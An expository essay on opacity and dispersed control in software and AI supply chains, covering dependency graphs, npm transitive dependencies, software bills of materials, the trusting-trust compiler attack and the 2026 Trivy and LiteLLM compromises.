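# Opacity and Lack of Control in Software and AI Systems Built from Third-Party Components

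## What opacity and lack of control mean in a system built by many parties

Few organisations now write all of their own software. A company that sells an app typically writes some of the code and takes the rest of the product from elsewhere, including packages of code that strangers publish, datasets, models that another firm has trained, and services that run on someone else's computers. A component is any part that somebody makes or runs separately. The supplier of a component is upstream of its users, and the users are downstream of the supplier. Most suppliers have suppliers too, so a firm is usually upstream of some parties and downstream of others.

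In a system built by many parties, opacity means that a party cannot see or understand something in the system that affects it. Lack of control means that the party cannot change it. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, although the two often occur together and people often discuss them as one. For example, an engineer who understands exactly why a supplier's change broke her product may still be unable to reverse it, while a supplier with full authority over a component may not know whose product will break when he edits it.

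*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One firm trains a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The app's developer then fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised body of data. Two unconnected hospitals supply that data. Four organisations therefore contribute to the product, not counting the suppliers of computing power, the language model's original training text, or other services.

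None of the four parties sees the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues that an actor in such a chain can usually see and control only what it manages itself. The hospitals know their own records but little about the model, and the firm that trained the language model may not know that the app exists.

### The app as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues represent this picture as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of points, called nodes, and E is a set of arrows between them, called edges. Each node is a component, which in their paper means a model or a dataset (they leave computing power and other inputs for later work). An edge from one node to another means that somebody used the first to make the second. In the app's graph, edges run from the language model v₀ and the hospital datasets v₁ and v₂ to the finished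 transcription model v₃.

A node with an edge directly into v is a parent of v. Any node with a path of edges to v is an ancestor of v, and v is its descendant. Software engineers use similar terms. A direct dependency is a component that the builder chose, and so a parent. A transitive dependency is an ancestor further back, included because another component needs it.

Every component v that has parents has a function hᵥ, which stands for whatever its maker does to turn the parents into v. For the transcription model, v₃ = h₃(v₀, v₁, v₂), where h₃ is the fine-tuning. The developer controls only h₃ in this formula.

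Hopkins and colleagues measure how far back the developer's knowledge goes in hops, with one hop for each edge. A party with knowledge up to m hops knows every ancestor within m edges of its component, and the edges between those ancestors. With m = 1, the developer knows about the language model and the two datasets. With m = 2, it also knows what went into each of them. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that in practice, the maker of a component typically knows its parents, sometimes its grandparents, and generally not the full graph.

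A hidden interaction is a link between upstream components that the developer cannot see because it lies more than one hop back. Suppose the first hospital once released some anonymised records for research, and the language model's maker included them in its training text. The same records now reach the app through both the language model and the hospital's dataset, but the developer assumes the two sources are independent. When the developer tests the finished app on that hospital's records, the app does well, partly because the language model was trained on them. Hopkins and colleagues describe a graph of this shape. The resulting model may be overconfident on the data that came in twice, even though neither source is faulty on its own. The developer does not know to watch for the problem and may be unable to repair it.

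The formal definition covers interactions between ancestors more than m hops away. Read strictly, it would exclude a link with one end inside that limit, such as the one in the paper's own illustration. It is more useful to read the definition loosely and count any upstream link the downstream party doesn't know about as a hidden interaction. A link can be hidden in this sense even if nobody concealed it. For example, the hospital that released the records may have announced the release on its website.

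### Changes that nobody downstream can undo

Dispersed control exists at a component when upstream parties could make a change that the component's maker cannot reverse by changing its own component.

Suppose that a different organisation owns each component. Let Hᵥ be the set of functions that the maker of v could choose for hᵥ, and let Aₘ be the set of v's ancestors within m hops. Control is m-dispersed at v if the makers of the ancestors in Aₘ could replace their functions, each choosing an h′ₐ from Hₐ, such that no h′ᵥ in Hᵥ restores v's original behaviour.

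The definition requires only that such a change be possible. A firm can therefore be in this position for years without noticing, if its suppliers have not yet made the change. Whether a firm is in this position also depends heavily on Hᵥ, which represents what the downstream party is able to do. A company that could train its own language model has a much larger Hᵥ than a start-up with three engineers.

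Suppose an outside service listens to the recording of each doctor's visit and sends the app one of three labels: A for routine, B for a follow-up within the month, or C for attention the same day. The app never receives the recording. It files the A's, books an appointment for each B, and pages a doctor for each C. Later, the service's owner merges two of the categories, and the service starts returning B for everything it used to label B or C.

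Let the old service be f, the new one f′ and the app's rule h. For two visits x and y, the old service returned B for x and C for y, but the new one returns B for both. To restore the old behaviour, the developer needs a new rule h′ for which h′(f′(x)) is "book an appointment" and h′(f′(y)) is "page a doctor". Both expressions equal h′(B), and a function cannot give two different outputs for the same input. The developer must either page a doctor for every B, which overloads the doctors, or book an appointment for every B, which leaves urgent patients waiting.

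Compare a different change, in which the owner merely swaps the letters, so that A now means urgent and C means routine. Once the developer has noticed, it swaps them back with a line of code. Each old label still has a new label of its own, and nothing is lost. The merger is irreversible because two visits that the app must treat differently now look identical when they arrive. (If the app had treated B and C alike from the start, the merger would have cost it nothing.)

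The developer may have a way around this if its app also receives the original input. Later in their paper, Hopkins and colleagues let a downstream component see that input as well as its parents' outputs: f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x)). A developer that had the recording itself could in principle tell an urgent visit from an ordinary one without any label. But it would have to build its own urgency detector, which is what it went to a supplier to avoid. Otherwise it must persuade the service's owner to reverse the change, or find another supplier.

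The developer in this example may know everything about the merger. Even if the owner published it in advance, with the code and the reasons for it, the distinction would still be lost.

### Not knowing the parts, and not being able to read them

Opacity can mean that a party does not know which components its product contains or how they are connected. It can also mean that the party knows a component is there but cannot tell what it does.

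A Stanford project to chart who depends on whom in the AI industry provides some evidence that outsiders lack knowledge of the parts. Cen (2025) described it in *AI Supply Chains*, a talk that shares its title with the paper she co-wrote. The actors are mostly well known, but the flows of models, data, infrastructure and money between them remain largely unexplored. Her team uses only public sources, such as press releases and filings with the US securities regulator, to find out what an outsider cannot learn. Confidentiality clauses in contracts between companies hide much of this information, and a company may describe a relationship differently in a press release and a regulatory filing. The talk is good evidence that these gaps exist but offers little indication of their size, because Cen gave no counts and the work was at an early stage.

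Even a complete list of parts would leave some opacity, since what counts as one part depends on how much of the system the observer can see. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service, which screens text for material that breaks a site's rules. An outside auditor sees one component, while someone with inside access sees a model, filters that act on its output, review queues and layers of customisation. They also note that people can download and examine an open model's learned numbers, but the software around the model can remain closed. A customer of a service that runs on an open model may therefore still be unable to see most of what happens to a request.

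People may know that a component is there and still be unable to read it. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company or state withholds the workings to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of expertise. Reading code is a specialised skill, so most of the people a system affects cannot understand its code even when the owner publishes every line. The third is scale. A machine-learning system combines so many features of its input, using rules it has adjusted itself, that even an expert with full access cannot explain what it does as a series of steps in human reasoning.

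All three kinds of opacity can arise in the transcription app, and they call for different remedies. If the language model's maker keeps its training data private, disclosure would help. If a hospital's lawyer receives the full technical documentation but cannot understand it, more disclosure will not help, but an independent expert might. The fine-tuned model is hard to understand even for the expert who built it, because the contributions to it have run together, which Hopkins and colleagues compare to the ingredients of a blended soup.

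Scale in Burrell's sense means more than size. In the SE Radio interview *Hyrum Wright on Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Wright, a senior engineer at the company, describes a code base of hundreds of millions of lines, which nobody could review by hand. A competent programmer can still read any given line and say what it does, whereas even an expert can't work out what a large trained model does by reading its numbers one at a time.

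Burrell was writing about individual algorithms. In a chain of suppliers, a developer can face several sources of opacity at once. One supplier may keep its component secret, another's component may be hard to understand because of its scale, and the people who might explain a component work for somebody else.

### The case for hiding

Not every component should be transparent to everyone who uses it. Software engineers hide things from one another on purpose, and the classic argument for doing so is more than fifty years old.

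Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how a team should divide a program into modules, meaning pieces of work that someone is responsible for. People expected three benefits from modules. Separate groups could work with little communication, which should shorten development. A group could change its own module drastically without requiring changes to the others. A reader could study the system one module at a time. Parnas argued that whether a project gets these benefits depends on how the team divides the program.

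His example is a program that builds an index from lines of text. It forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. The conventional design has separate modules for reading, shifting, sorting and printing the lines. All of these modules work directly on the stored text, so the author of each must know exactly how the lines are stored in memory, including that four characters are packed into each unit of storage. If the storage format later changes, every module has to change too.

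In Parnas's alternative, one module handles storage and the others never access the stored text directly. They call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word of the tenth line. Only the storage module's programmer needs to know how that character is stored, and changing the storage method requires changing only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. The designer assigns each module one decision to hide from the rest of the system and chooses an interface, the functions and guarantees visible from outside, that reveals as little as possible about the inside.

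Parnas criticized his own design by this standard. His specification for the module that produces the shifts stated their order, which the other modules did not need. This ruled out some good ways to build the module, and he called it a design error.

Accepting some opacity also has economic benefits. Hopkins and colleagues recall that in early machine learning, a single organisation or even a single researcher collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Open datasets, methods for adapting existing models and, after 2022, general-purpose language models allowed organisations to divide the work. This lowered costs and let each firm specialise, which Hopkins and colleagues regard as a sign of a healthy industry. The transcription app's developer does not have to know how to train a language model from scratch, and the hospitals do not have to employ machine-learning engineers. A customer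 who insisted on understanding every component as well as its supplier does would lose much of the benefit of specialisation.

So hiding is harmless as long as the interface specifies everything about the component that matters to its users, and the component conforms to it. The storage module meets this condition about as well as anything can. A request for the third character returns the third character, however memory is laid out. The layout can affect speed, and Parnas conceded that his design would run slowly unless the team implemented it with some care. The condition is much harder to meet for the language model in the transcription app. The developer cares about, among other things, how well the model handles elderly patients, regional accents and the names of rare drugs, and it is hard to imagine a specification that covers all of that.

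Parnas also had in mind groups working on a common project. If the storage group changed something it should not have, the other groups could presumably complain, but if the groups were separate companies, whether they could would depend on the contract.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Even a careful specification is limited because users also build on behavior they observe while using the component, whether or not the specification covers it.

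Under Hyrum's law, named after Hyrum Wright, once an API (the interface through which one program uses another) has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour that users can observe, whatever its maker promised. For instance, customers will come to count on the speed they are used to, even if the supplier promised nothing about speed. In an interview with SE Radio, Wright says that he did not name the law and that others had noticed the effect before him. The law came out of years of maintenance across Google's code, in which changes as small as rewording a log message made somebody's tests fail.

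One of his cases shows that maintainers can control their code without knowing how others depend on it. His colleagues were reorganising a basic file-handling library when they edited a comment, a note to human readers that has no effect on what a program does. The edit moved the code below it, which changed the line numbers. Tests elsewhere began to fail because somebody had copied an error message word for word into a test, including the number of the line that produced it. The maintainers had every right to edit their own comment and no way of guessing that anyone relied on its length. They found out only because they ran all the tests as a precaution. A supplier whose users work at thousands of other companies cannot run all of those users' tests.

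Something very similar happened across companies on January 30, 2023. GitHub, a service where programmers store and share source code, lets anyone download a project's files as a compressed archive. It creates these archives on demand with Git, a separately maintained program. GitHub upgraded to a new version of Git that used a different compression routine by default. According to GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes*, the files inside the archives were identical after the upgrade, but the bytes of the archives differed slightly.

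Many projects had relied on those bytes staying the same. They had downloaded an archive once and recorded its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. Whenever a user later fetched the archive, the user's software recalculated the hash and compared it with the record. Now the two did not match, so the software stopped. This was the correct response, because a mismatch does not show whether someone tampered with the file or it was only compressed differently.

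The downstream projects had knowledge but not control. Anyone could unpack an archive and confirm that the files were intact, but only GitHub could make its servers return the old bytes, so the projects complained and GitHub rolled the change back. Control was not dispersed by the strict definition, because each project could have recorded new hashes and carried on. But each would have had to do that work itself, while GitHub could undo the change for everyone at once. GitHub resembled the maintainers of Google's library in that it knew Git's default had changed but did not expect the change to affect so many communities.

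Who was at fault is debatable. *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds*, an account by the engineer Conrod, calls the episode a classic example of Hyrum's law and the blame that fell on GitHub mostly undeserved. Conrod knew of no documented guarantee that the hashes would stay the same, and he considers it a mistake to rely on a guarantee that nobody made. That seems right but incomplete, since GitHub conceded that it had not always been clear about its position, and users had little reason to doubt behaviour that had worked well for them.

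GitHub had never meant to guarantee that its archives would stay the same, but it then promised to keep them stable, byte for byte, for at least a year from February 21, 2023, and to give six months' notice of any later change, with an exception for serious security flaws. It would like to fix some defects in the archive formats, such as the timestamps embedded in zip files, but will work around them for the foreseeable future.

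## How software comes to contain parts its makers never chose

The projects that broke when GitHub changed its archives had decided to download something from GitHub, but developers don't choose most of the outside code in a modern program. They pick a handful of packages, and a tool automatically fetches those packages, the packages they need, and any further packages those need.

### From a short list to a full installation

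Suppose the developer of the transcription app writes it in JavaScript and uses npm, which is both a public package registry and the tool that installs packages from it. She lists her direct dependencies in a file called package.json. Each entry gives a package's name and a version constraint, which specifies the versions she will accept.

npm expects version numbers to follow a convention called semantic versioning. In version 1.2.3, the 1 should go up when a release breaks existing uses, the 2 when it adds features, and the 3 when it only fixes bugs. As He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) explain in *Pinning Is Futile*, the constraint "^1.2.0" accepts anything from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, while "~1.2.0" stops short of 1.3.0 and a plain "1.2.0" accepts only that version. When a developer adds a package, npm writes a constraint of the "^" kind unless she says otherwise. Bug fixes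 then arrive without any work on her part, but she has also agreed in advance to run releases that nobody has written yet.

A program called a resolver turns the list into an installation. Suppose the developer declares two packages, A and B. The resolver takes the newest version of A that fits her constraint, reads A's own package.json, and finds that A requires a package C, at version 3.0.0 or later but below 4.0.0. B also requires C, but at version 3.1.0 or later and below 3.2.0. If the registry holds C in versions 3.0.5, 3.1.4 and 3.2.0, then 3.1.4 is the newest version that satisfies both requirements. C requires a package E, so the resolver fetches E as well. It stops when it has every required package, which in this example means four packages, although the developer declared only two.

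The full set is the transitive closure of what she declared. If R(v) is the set of packages that v requires directly, the closure T(v) contains R(v) together with the closure of every package in R(v):

T(v) = R(v) ∪ ⋃ T(u), taken over all u in R(v).

Sometimes no single version of a package meets the requirements of every package that depends on it. If B accepted only versions of C below 3.0.0, many package systems would leave the developer to resolve the conflict, but npm can install two versions of C side by side. It uses rules of thumb to limit such duplicates, because no known method quickly finds the arrangement with the fewest in every large case.

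The same two lines can also produce different installations on different days. If C's maintainers publish version 3.1.5 tonight, a fresh installation tomorrow may contain it. npm therefore offers a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the closure so that later installations match. Lockfiles have limits, as He and his co-authors point out. A lockfile works only for the application at the end of the chain. A's maintainers may keep one for their own use, but they cannot pass it on to the people who install A. Whenever the developer regenerates her lockfile, packages may again change to other versions within their allowed ranges. Until she does, she misses any fixes that other maintainers have published.

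The developer chooses only the packages named in her own file and which versions of them she will accept. She can read the lockfile and decide when to refresh it. But A's and B's maintainers chose C, and C's maintainers chose E. Requiring exact versions of A and B would not change that, because the constraints on C and E are in other people's files. If she objects to E, she can drop a package she wanted, force in a substitute that may not be compatible, or try to persuade C's maintainers.

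Distance in the graph does not protect the developer either. Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, noted that JavaScript did not separate packages' privileges, so any third-party package had all the privileges of the application that used it. In the transcription app, E could read the same patient recordings as the developer's own code.

### How much arrives this way

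Zimmermann and his co-authors analysed the published metadata of npm up to April 2018, which covered 676,539 packages and 199,327 maintainers. A maintainer in their sense is an account that can publish new versions of a package. For each package p they counted the packages in its closure, which they called implicitly trusted, and then the maintainers of all those packages:

ITM(p) = ⋃ M(q), taken over all implicitly trusted packages q, where M(q) is the set of q's maintainers.

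Installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Between 2011 and 2018, the average number of direct dependencies rose only from 1.3 to 2.8, but the average number of transitive dependencies rose to about 80, because each added package brings in its own dependencies, which bring in theirs.

These figures are rough. The study also counted how many packages depend on a given package, and put the average at about 230. The paper notes that this should equal the average number of packages a given package depends on, because both averages count the same pairs. The figures are also eight years old, and later studies have counted different things. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) compared 50 popular projects in each of ten package systems, including npm and Maven, the main one for Java.

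| Source | What the count covers | Direct | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | All npm packages, 2018, mean | 2.8 | about 80 |
| He and colleagues | 10,000 popular, maintained npm packages, median | 3 | 11 |
| He and colleagues | 10,000 GitHub projects that use npm, median | 11 | 150 |
| Arafat | 50 popular npm packages, development tools included, mean | 30.9 | 52.8 |
| Arafat | 50 popular Maven projects, mean | 5.4 | 74.9 |

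Each row of the table describes a different population, so the table does not show a trend. The mean can also mislead, because a minority of very large graphs pulls it up. The npm packages in the 2025 sample had a mean of about 66 transitive dependencies but a median of 11. The GitHub projects are a better guide for product developers, since they are mostly applications and sit at the end of the dependency chain. Their median is 150 when counting only what goes into the finished program, and 848 when development tools are included.

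Arafat's totals for npm and Maven are nearly the same, at about 84 and 80, although programmers often single out npm for its many tiny packages. He puts more weight on the average ratio of transitive to direct dependencies, which is 24.7 for Maven and 4.3 for npm. This comparison is less reliable, because he included development tools for npm but not for Maven, and 50 projects is a small sample for a ratio that varies as widely as Maven's.

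Counting rules matter just as much in Python. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 129.6 transitive dependencies across 378,573 Python packages, while Arafat found 6.1 for the popular packages he studied. *PyPitfall* counts a package again each time it appears in a tree. Its trees have about 48 million entries in total but only 57,767 different packages.

The most ambitious count of the software under an AI product is in Cesarano and Monperrus's *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). They listed the jobs an AI system needs done, such as preparing data, training a model, searching documents, serving answers and keeping logs. A language model suggested open-source projects for each job, and they kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then resolved the dependencies of the 48 remaining projects,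 using each project's normal package manager.

The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including the dependencies of those dependencies, and so on, brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages another 309 million, so an operator who chooses the 48 projects also gets nearly four lines of package code for every line of project code. Even the 4,664 direct dependencies were chosen by the projects' developers, not by the operator.

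Cesarano and Monperrus call the stack representative rather than exhaustive, and they do not claim that any company runs this exact combination. A small firm might use a fraction of it, but their method also misses many dependencies. For components written in C and C++, they read only the direct dependencies from build files. They also left out links that no package file declares, such as a program's reliance on the operating system or graphics drivers. The total of 11,508 is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of a large AI system built from open-source parts, but not to the size of a typical one.

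### Many small risks, and why they are not independent

A small risk per package adds up over thousands of packages. Suppose that over some period each package has a one in 100,000 chance of falling under an attacker's control, and that each package's fate is independent of the others'. The figure is invented for the arithmetic. The chance that at least one of n packages falls is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

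For the 48 projects alone, this comes to about 0.05%. For 11,508 packages it is about 10.9%, or roughly one in nine.

Independence is a poor assumption because packages share maintainers. The average npm maintainer controlled almost 4.5 packages in 2018, and anyone who takes over such an account gets all of them. If the 11,508 packages belonged to about 1,151 accounts with ten packages each, and each account had a one in 100,000 chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise would fall to about 1.1%. But each compromise would take ten packages, so the expected number of compromised packages would not change. An estimate that considers only the chance of any compromise therefore makes a system seem safer when its packages are concentrated in fewer accounts.

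Having more maintainers can also increase a package's exposure, because any one maintainer's account can publish a new version. The 5,000 most popular npm packages had an average of 2.83 maintainers each. If the risk comes from individual accounts, a package with three maintainers is about three times as exposed as a package with one. Largely for this reason, *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), which measures the dependency trees of Python libraries, counts distinct maintainer accounts as well as packages.

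The number of packages each account can affect also varies far more in reality than in the ten-package example. Zimmermann and his co-authors found 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 npm packages, and calculated that 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry. Most developers who depend on those 20 maintainers have probably never heard of them.

### Pages that finish loading somewhere else

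A developer who installs packages can at least inspect the result before releasing it, but the visitor's browser assembles much of a web page at each visit. The page links to some scripts from other companies, and those scripts can load more from companies that the page's own code doesn't reference.

In October 2016, Kumar, Ma and colleagues tried to load the front pages of the million most popular sites and recorded which resource triggered each request (*Security Challenges in an Increasingly Tangled Web*, 2017). In their terms, if a newspaper's page loads a script from an advertising exchange and that script loads something from another advertising firm, the newspaper trusts the exchange explicitly and the other firm implicitly. About 33% of the sites loaded at least one implicitly trusted resource, and 9% loaded an implicitly trusted script. An unwanted picture can embarrass a site or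 mislead a visitor, but a script can do more because it is a program that runs on the page.

*The Chain of Implicit Trust* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2019) found such chains on about half of the 200,000 most popular sites. The gap between 33% and half is not good evidence of growth, because the samples differ and a chain between two domains may stay within one company, as when Facebook's scripts fetch files from Facebook's own storage. About 85% of the sites had chains of fewer than three levels. The longest chain, on a Russian news site, had 38 levels but involved only two outside domains, which called each other back and forth.

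Site operators have trouble even finding out who their suppliers are. One advertising company in the 2016 data, Casale Media, loaded content from 65 outside domains, and the three most common appeared only 5 to 7% of the time. An operator who checked her own page would probably see different firms from the ones her next visitor got. When Ikram and his co-authors reloaded 1,500 sites every day for about two and a half weeks, an average of 35 directly loaded domains and 232 indirectly loaded ones disappeared from one day to the next. Together, the domains that disappeared made up about 5% of all those they saw.

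The web's closest equivalent to a lockfile is subresource integrity. A page's author specifies a script's hash, and the browser rejects any file that does not match it. Fewer than 1% of sites used this feature in 2016, and it cannot cover scripts the author does not know about.

Even a script that a site chose directly can get a new owner. Many sites loaded code from the domain polyfill.io to make newer web features work in older browsers. In 2024 a new owner took over the domain, and it later served malicious code to some of those sites' visitors, though the sites' operators had edited nothing. Once they learned of the problem, operators could remove the link from their pages, but a site that received the script through another supplier's code had no link of its own to remove.

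### A package that vanished and a package nobody could find

In March 2016 the developer of left-pad, an 11-line npm package that lengthened text by adding characters at the front, withdrew it from the registry. A large share of npm's packages depended on it, directly or indirectly, and could no longer be installed. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) notes that Meta's React, a widely used package for building web interfaces, was affected although it did not depend on left-pad directly. Developers noticed immediately because their installations stopped with an error. Most could have written the 11 lines themselves in a few minutes, but the reference to left-pad was in someone else's package, and the registry's operator had to restore the original.

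npm's dependency counts stopped climbing for a while around 2016, and Zimmermann and his co-authors, following earlier researchers, suspect that left-pad was the reason. They checked that the pause was not just an effect of the author's other packages disappearing at the same time. If developers did become more careful, it did not last, since the number of maintainers that an average package trusted almost doubled over the three years to 2018. Very small packages remain common as well. *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) classes 17.92% of npm packages as trivial, in a registry that held over 3.5 million by July 2025.

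In December 2021 a serious flaw, known as Log4Shell, became public in Log4j, a Java component that programs use to record their own activity. Log4j's maintainers published repairs, but an organisation could apply them only where it knew it had Log4j, and many did not know because they had no inventory of their software's components. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) repeats estimates that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices and 93% of enterprise cloud environments. These are headline figures, not counts from an inventory.

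Arafat's illustration of an ordinary Java project shows why the search was hard. The project's file declares eight packages, but the resolved tree contains 127. If Log4j is one of the other 119, it will not appear in that file. A flawed component also goes on working normally, unlike a missing one, which stops an installation. A Java developer could at least use the package manager to list the whole tree. A hospital that had bought a finished product had no tree to inspect, so it had to wait for the vendor to look, and the vendor might have been waiting for a supplier of its own.

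### A list of parts

The usual remedy for this ignorance is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the software's components. A typical entry gives a component's name, version and supplier, an identifier for looking it up in databases, and its relation to the other entries, so a reader can tell which component brought in which.

If the hospital had had an SBOM for every product it used, it could have searched the SBOMs for Log4j on the day of the announcement and learned which products contained an affected version and which vendors to call. It would still have needed those vendors to ship updates, but it could have disconnected the most exposed machines in the meantime.

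All of this depends on the list being complete, but real SBOMs are incomplete for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. Some components are not in the package. *zkSBOM* (2026) describes how a Java library can mark a dependency as "provided", meaning the library's developer will not bundle it and expects the machine that runs the program to supply it. A list made from the library's files alone would miss it. Programs also commonly ship inside container images, which bundle an application with the system software it needs. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that builders layer these images and add packages from several package systems, so no single file lists everything inside.

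Researchers run into similar gaps when they try to count dependencies. When He et al. reconstructed past dependency graphs, resolution succeeded for 83.6% of npm packages and 87.7% of GitHub projects. Most of the failures came from faulty version constraints and packages missing from the registry. These are not completeness rates for SBOMs, because rebuilding old graphs is harder than listing the parts of a current product, but a tool that makes an SBOM from package files has to work from the same files. An SBOM also describes one build, so it would be of little help with the advertising scripts on a web page, where the parts change between visits.

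### Code that never runs

Most of those 392 million lines may never run. A program may use one function from a package that has hundreds, and a flaw in the rest cannot hurt it. Security scanners commonly raise an alarm for such flaws anyway, because they match the names and versions of a program's packages against a database of known flaws. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey of npm developers complained of "too much noise" in security alerts, which made the real threats hard to pick out.

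Flawed code is reachable if some path of calls leads to it from the product's own code. It is exploitable if an attacker could use the flaw in that product. Reachable code may not be exploitable, because exploitation can also depend on the product's settings and the machine it runs on. A supplier can publish a machine-readable statement of whether a known flaw affects a particular product, in a format called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). The hospital might learn from an SBOM that a product contains a flawed component, then check the VEX statement to see whether the flaw affects that product.

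Shi and his co-authors tested how well AI agents can make this judgement. To provide reliable answers for the test, five annotators examined 75 pairings of a real open-source project with a known flaw in one of its dependencies. They judged the project unaffected in 53 pairings (70.7%). In 38 of those, the program could not reach the flawed code. In the other 15, a setting or the environment prevented the harm, or the flawed code was absent.

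The figure supports the objection but does not measure how many alerts are false in general, because the cases came from 35 very popular projects on GitHub, and only from proposed changes that mentioned a known flaw and edited a dependency file. Each judgement also took roughly half an hour. The best of the nine AI models did fairly well on the basic question, but Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 12% of the cases in which the project was affected, and GPT-5.5 missed about 27%. Missing a case is the worse mistake, because the owner then leaves the flaw in place.

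The objection is much weaker against removal and deliberate tampering. When left-pad disappeared, installations failed even for programs that would never have called it. Whoever takes over a package can also change what it does and when. Zimmermann and his co-authors noted that an npm package could run its own script during installation, with the permissions of the person installing it. Code that the product never calls may therefore still run on the developer's machine.

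A VEX statement can also become outdated. If a product is safe only because of a default setting, it stops being safe when a customer changes that setting, and the supplier who wrote the statement may never find out.

### What a name and a version leave out

Another complaint about SBOMs is that they list components without describing what each one does, how carefully its maintainers work, or who else could publish its next version. If someone tampered with a package yesterday, today's SBOM would still list it with the right name and a plausible version number.

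Plenty of engineers knew what Log4j did and, within days of Log4Shell's disclosure, what was wrong with it. They did not know which systems contained it, and a list of each system's components would have told them. Some further information would also be easy to provide. Zimmermann and his co-authors suggested that npm display how many packages and maintainers each package implicitly trusts, which would at least warn developers before they add one.

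The complaint is stronger for AI systems, where the important parts include models and datasets. AI bills of materials extend SBOMs to cover these. Cesarano and Monperrus, who count poor traceability among four gaps in AI supply chains, object that such documents describe components one at a time and do not connect them across organisations. Suppliers may also leave things out because a licence forbids them to disclose training data, a training method is a trade secret, or disclosure could expose them to lawsuits.

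An AI bill of materials for the transcription app would list the language model and the two hospital datasets, which the developer already knows about. She would not learn that the language model had also been trained on the first hospital's records unless the model's maker listed its training text in enough detail to identify those records and both lists used the same name for them.

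## How a compromised supplier reaches everyone downstream

A complete list of parts would tell the transcription app's developer whose code she runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that no amount of reading source code is enough to establish that a program can be trusted, so she could still have doubts even if the source code of every part were public.

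### What the source code cannot settle

People write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. A compiler has source code too, often written in the language it compiles. An older version of such a compiler produces each new one.

Thompson described a compiler with two alterations. The first makes it add a secret way in when it compiles the program that checks passwords. The second makes it add both alterations when it compiles a compiler. An attacker who compiles the altered source once can then restore the original source, and the binary will pass the alterations on to every later version. An auditor who reads the source of the password program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. Recompiling everything from the clean source doesn't help, because the altered compiler does the recompiling. Thompson concluded: "You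 can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He noted that he could have made the same point with any program that handles other programs.

David A. Wheeler replied in a 2005 paper and, at greater length, in his 2009 doctoral thesis. His method, diverse double-compiling, tests one compiler with the help of another. Write C[s] for the binary that compiler C produces from source s. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T a different compiler that can also compile s. The tester makes two binaries and compares the second with A, bit by bit:

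B₁ = T[s]

B₂ = B₁[s]

B₁ will not match A, because T translates the same source into different instructions. But if nobody has tampered with A, both are translations of one program and should produce the same output from the same input. A produces a copy of itself from s, provided its makers built the released binary by compiling s with the compiler itself, so B₁ should also produce A from s. If A contains Thompson's alterations, it still produces A from s, which is why recompiling with A doesn't reveal them. T built B₁ from the clean source, so B₁ has no alterations to insert, and B₂ differs from A.

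The method assumes that T contains no alterations of its own that affect s, though T may be slow or faulty in other ways. Compiling the same source must also give the same output every time. The tester needs the exact source of A, and a machine and a comparison program that she can trust. Ordinary defects can also cause a mismatch. In Wheeler's trial on a small C compiler, defects in that compiler made the first comparisons fail.

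A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If somebody wrote the backdoor into s itself, both binaries contain it. The tester has also shifted some of her trust to T, but this is still an improvement because she chooses T, and an attacker would have had to tamper with whichever compiler she picked.

### From a security scanner to an AI gateway

A build pipeline turns source code into a release through a series of automated steps. It consists of many programs and the machines they run on, and much of it comes from third parties. In March 2026, attackers used one such program, a security scanner called Trivy, to reach the users of products that had only passed through it during the build.

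Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a tool that searches software for known flaws. According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub in late February. They stole an access token, a string of characters that a program uses as a password, and according to Akamai (2026) they used it about three weeks later. On March 19 they published malicious releases of Trivy and of two tools that run it on GitHub. The releases collected credentials (passwords, tokens and keys) from the machines that ran them. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) records that copies stayed on Docker Hub, a registry of container images, until Docker and Aqua removed them on the morning of March 23.

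Meanwhile the attackers, a group researchers call TeamPCP, spread through npm and tampered with a Checkmarx scanner between March 20 and 23, according to the security company Integrity360 (2026). Datadog Security Labs lists Aqua's internal GitHub account as another target.

On March 24 the attackers reached LiteLLM, a gateway that lets an application use many AI providers through a single interface. The transcription app's developer might use it to switch between language models without rewriting her code. Two malicious versions that stole credentials appeared on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, the first at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline ran as a security check. The early evidence suggested that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages straight to PyPI. The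 malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source code.

Three days later the attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx's Python package, which developers use to add telephone services to their programs.

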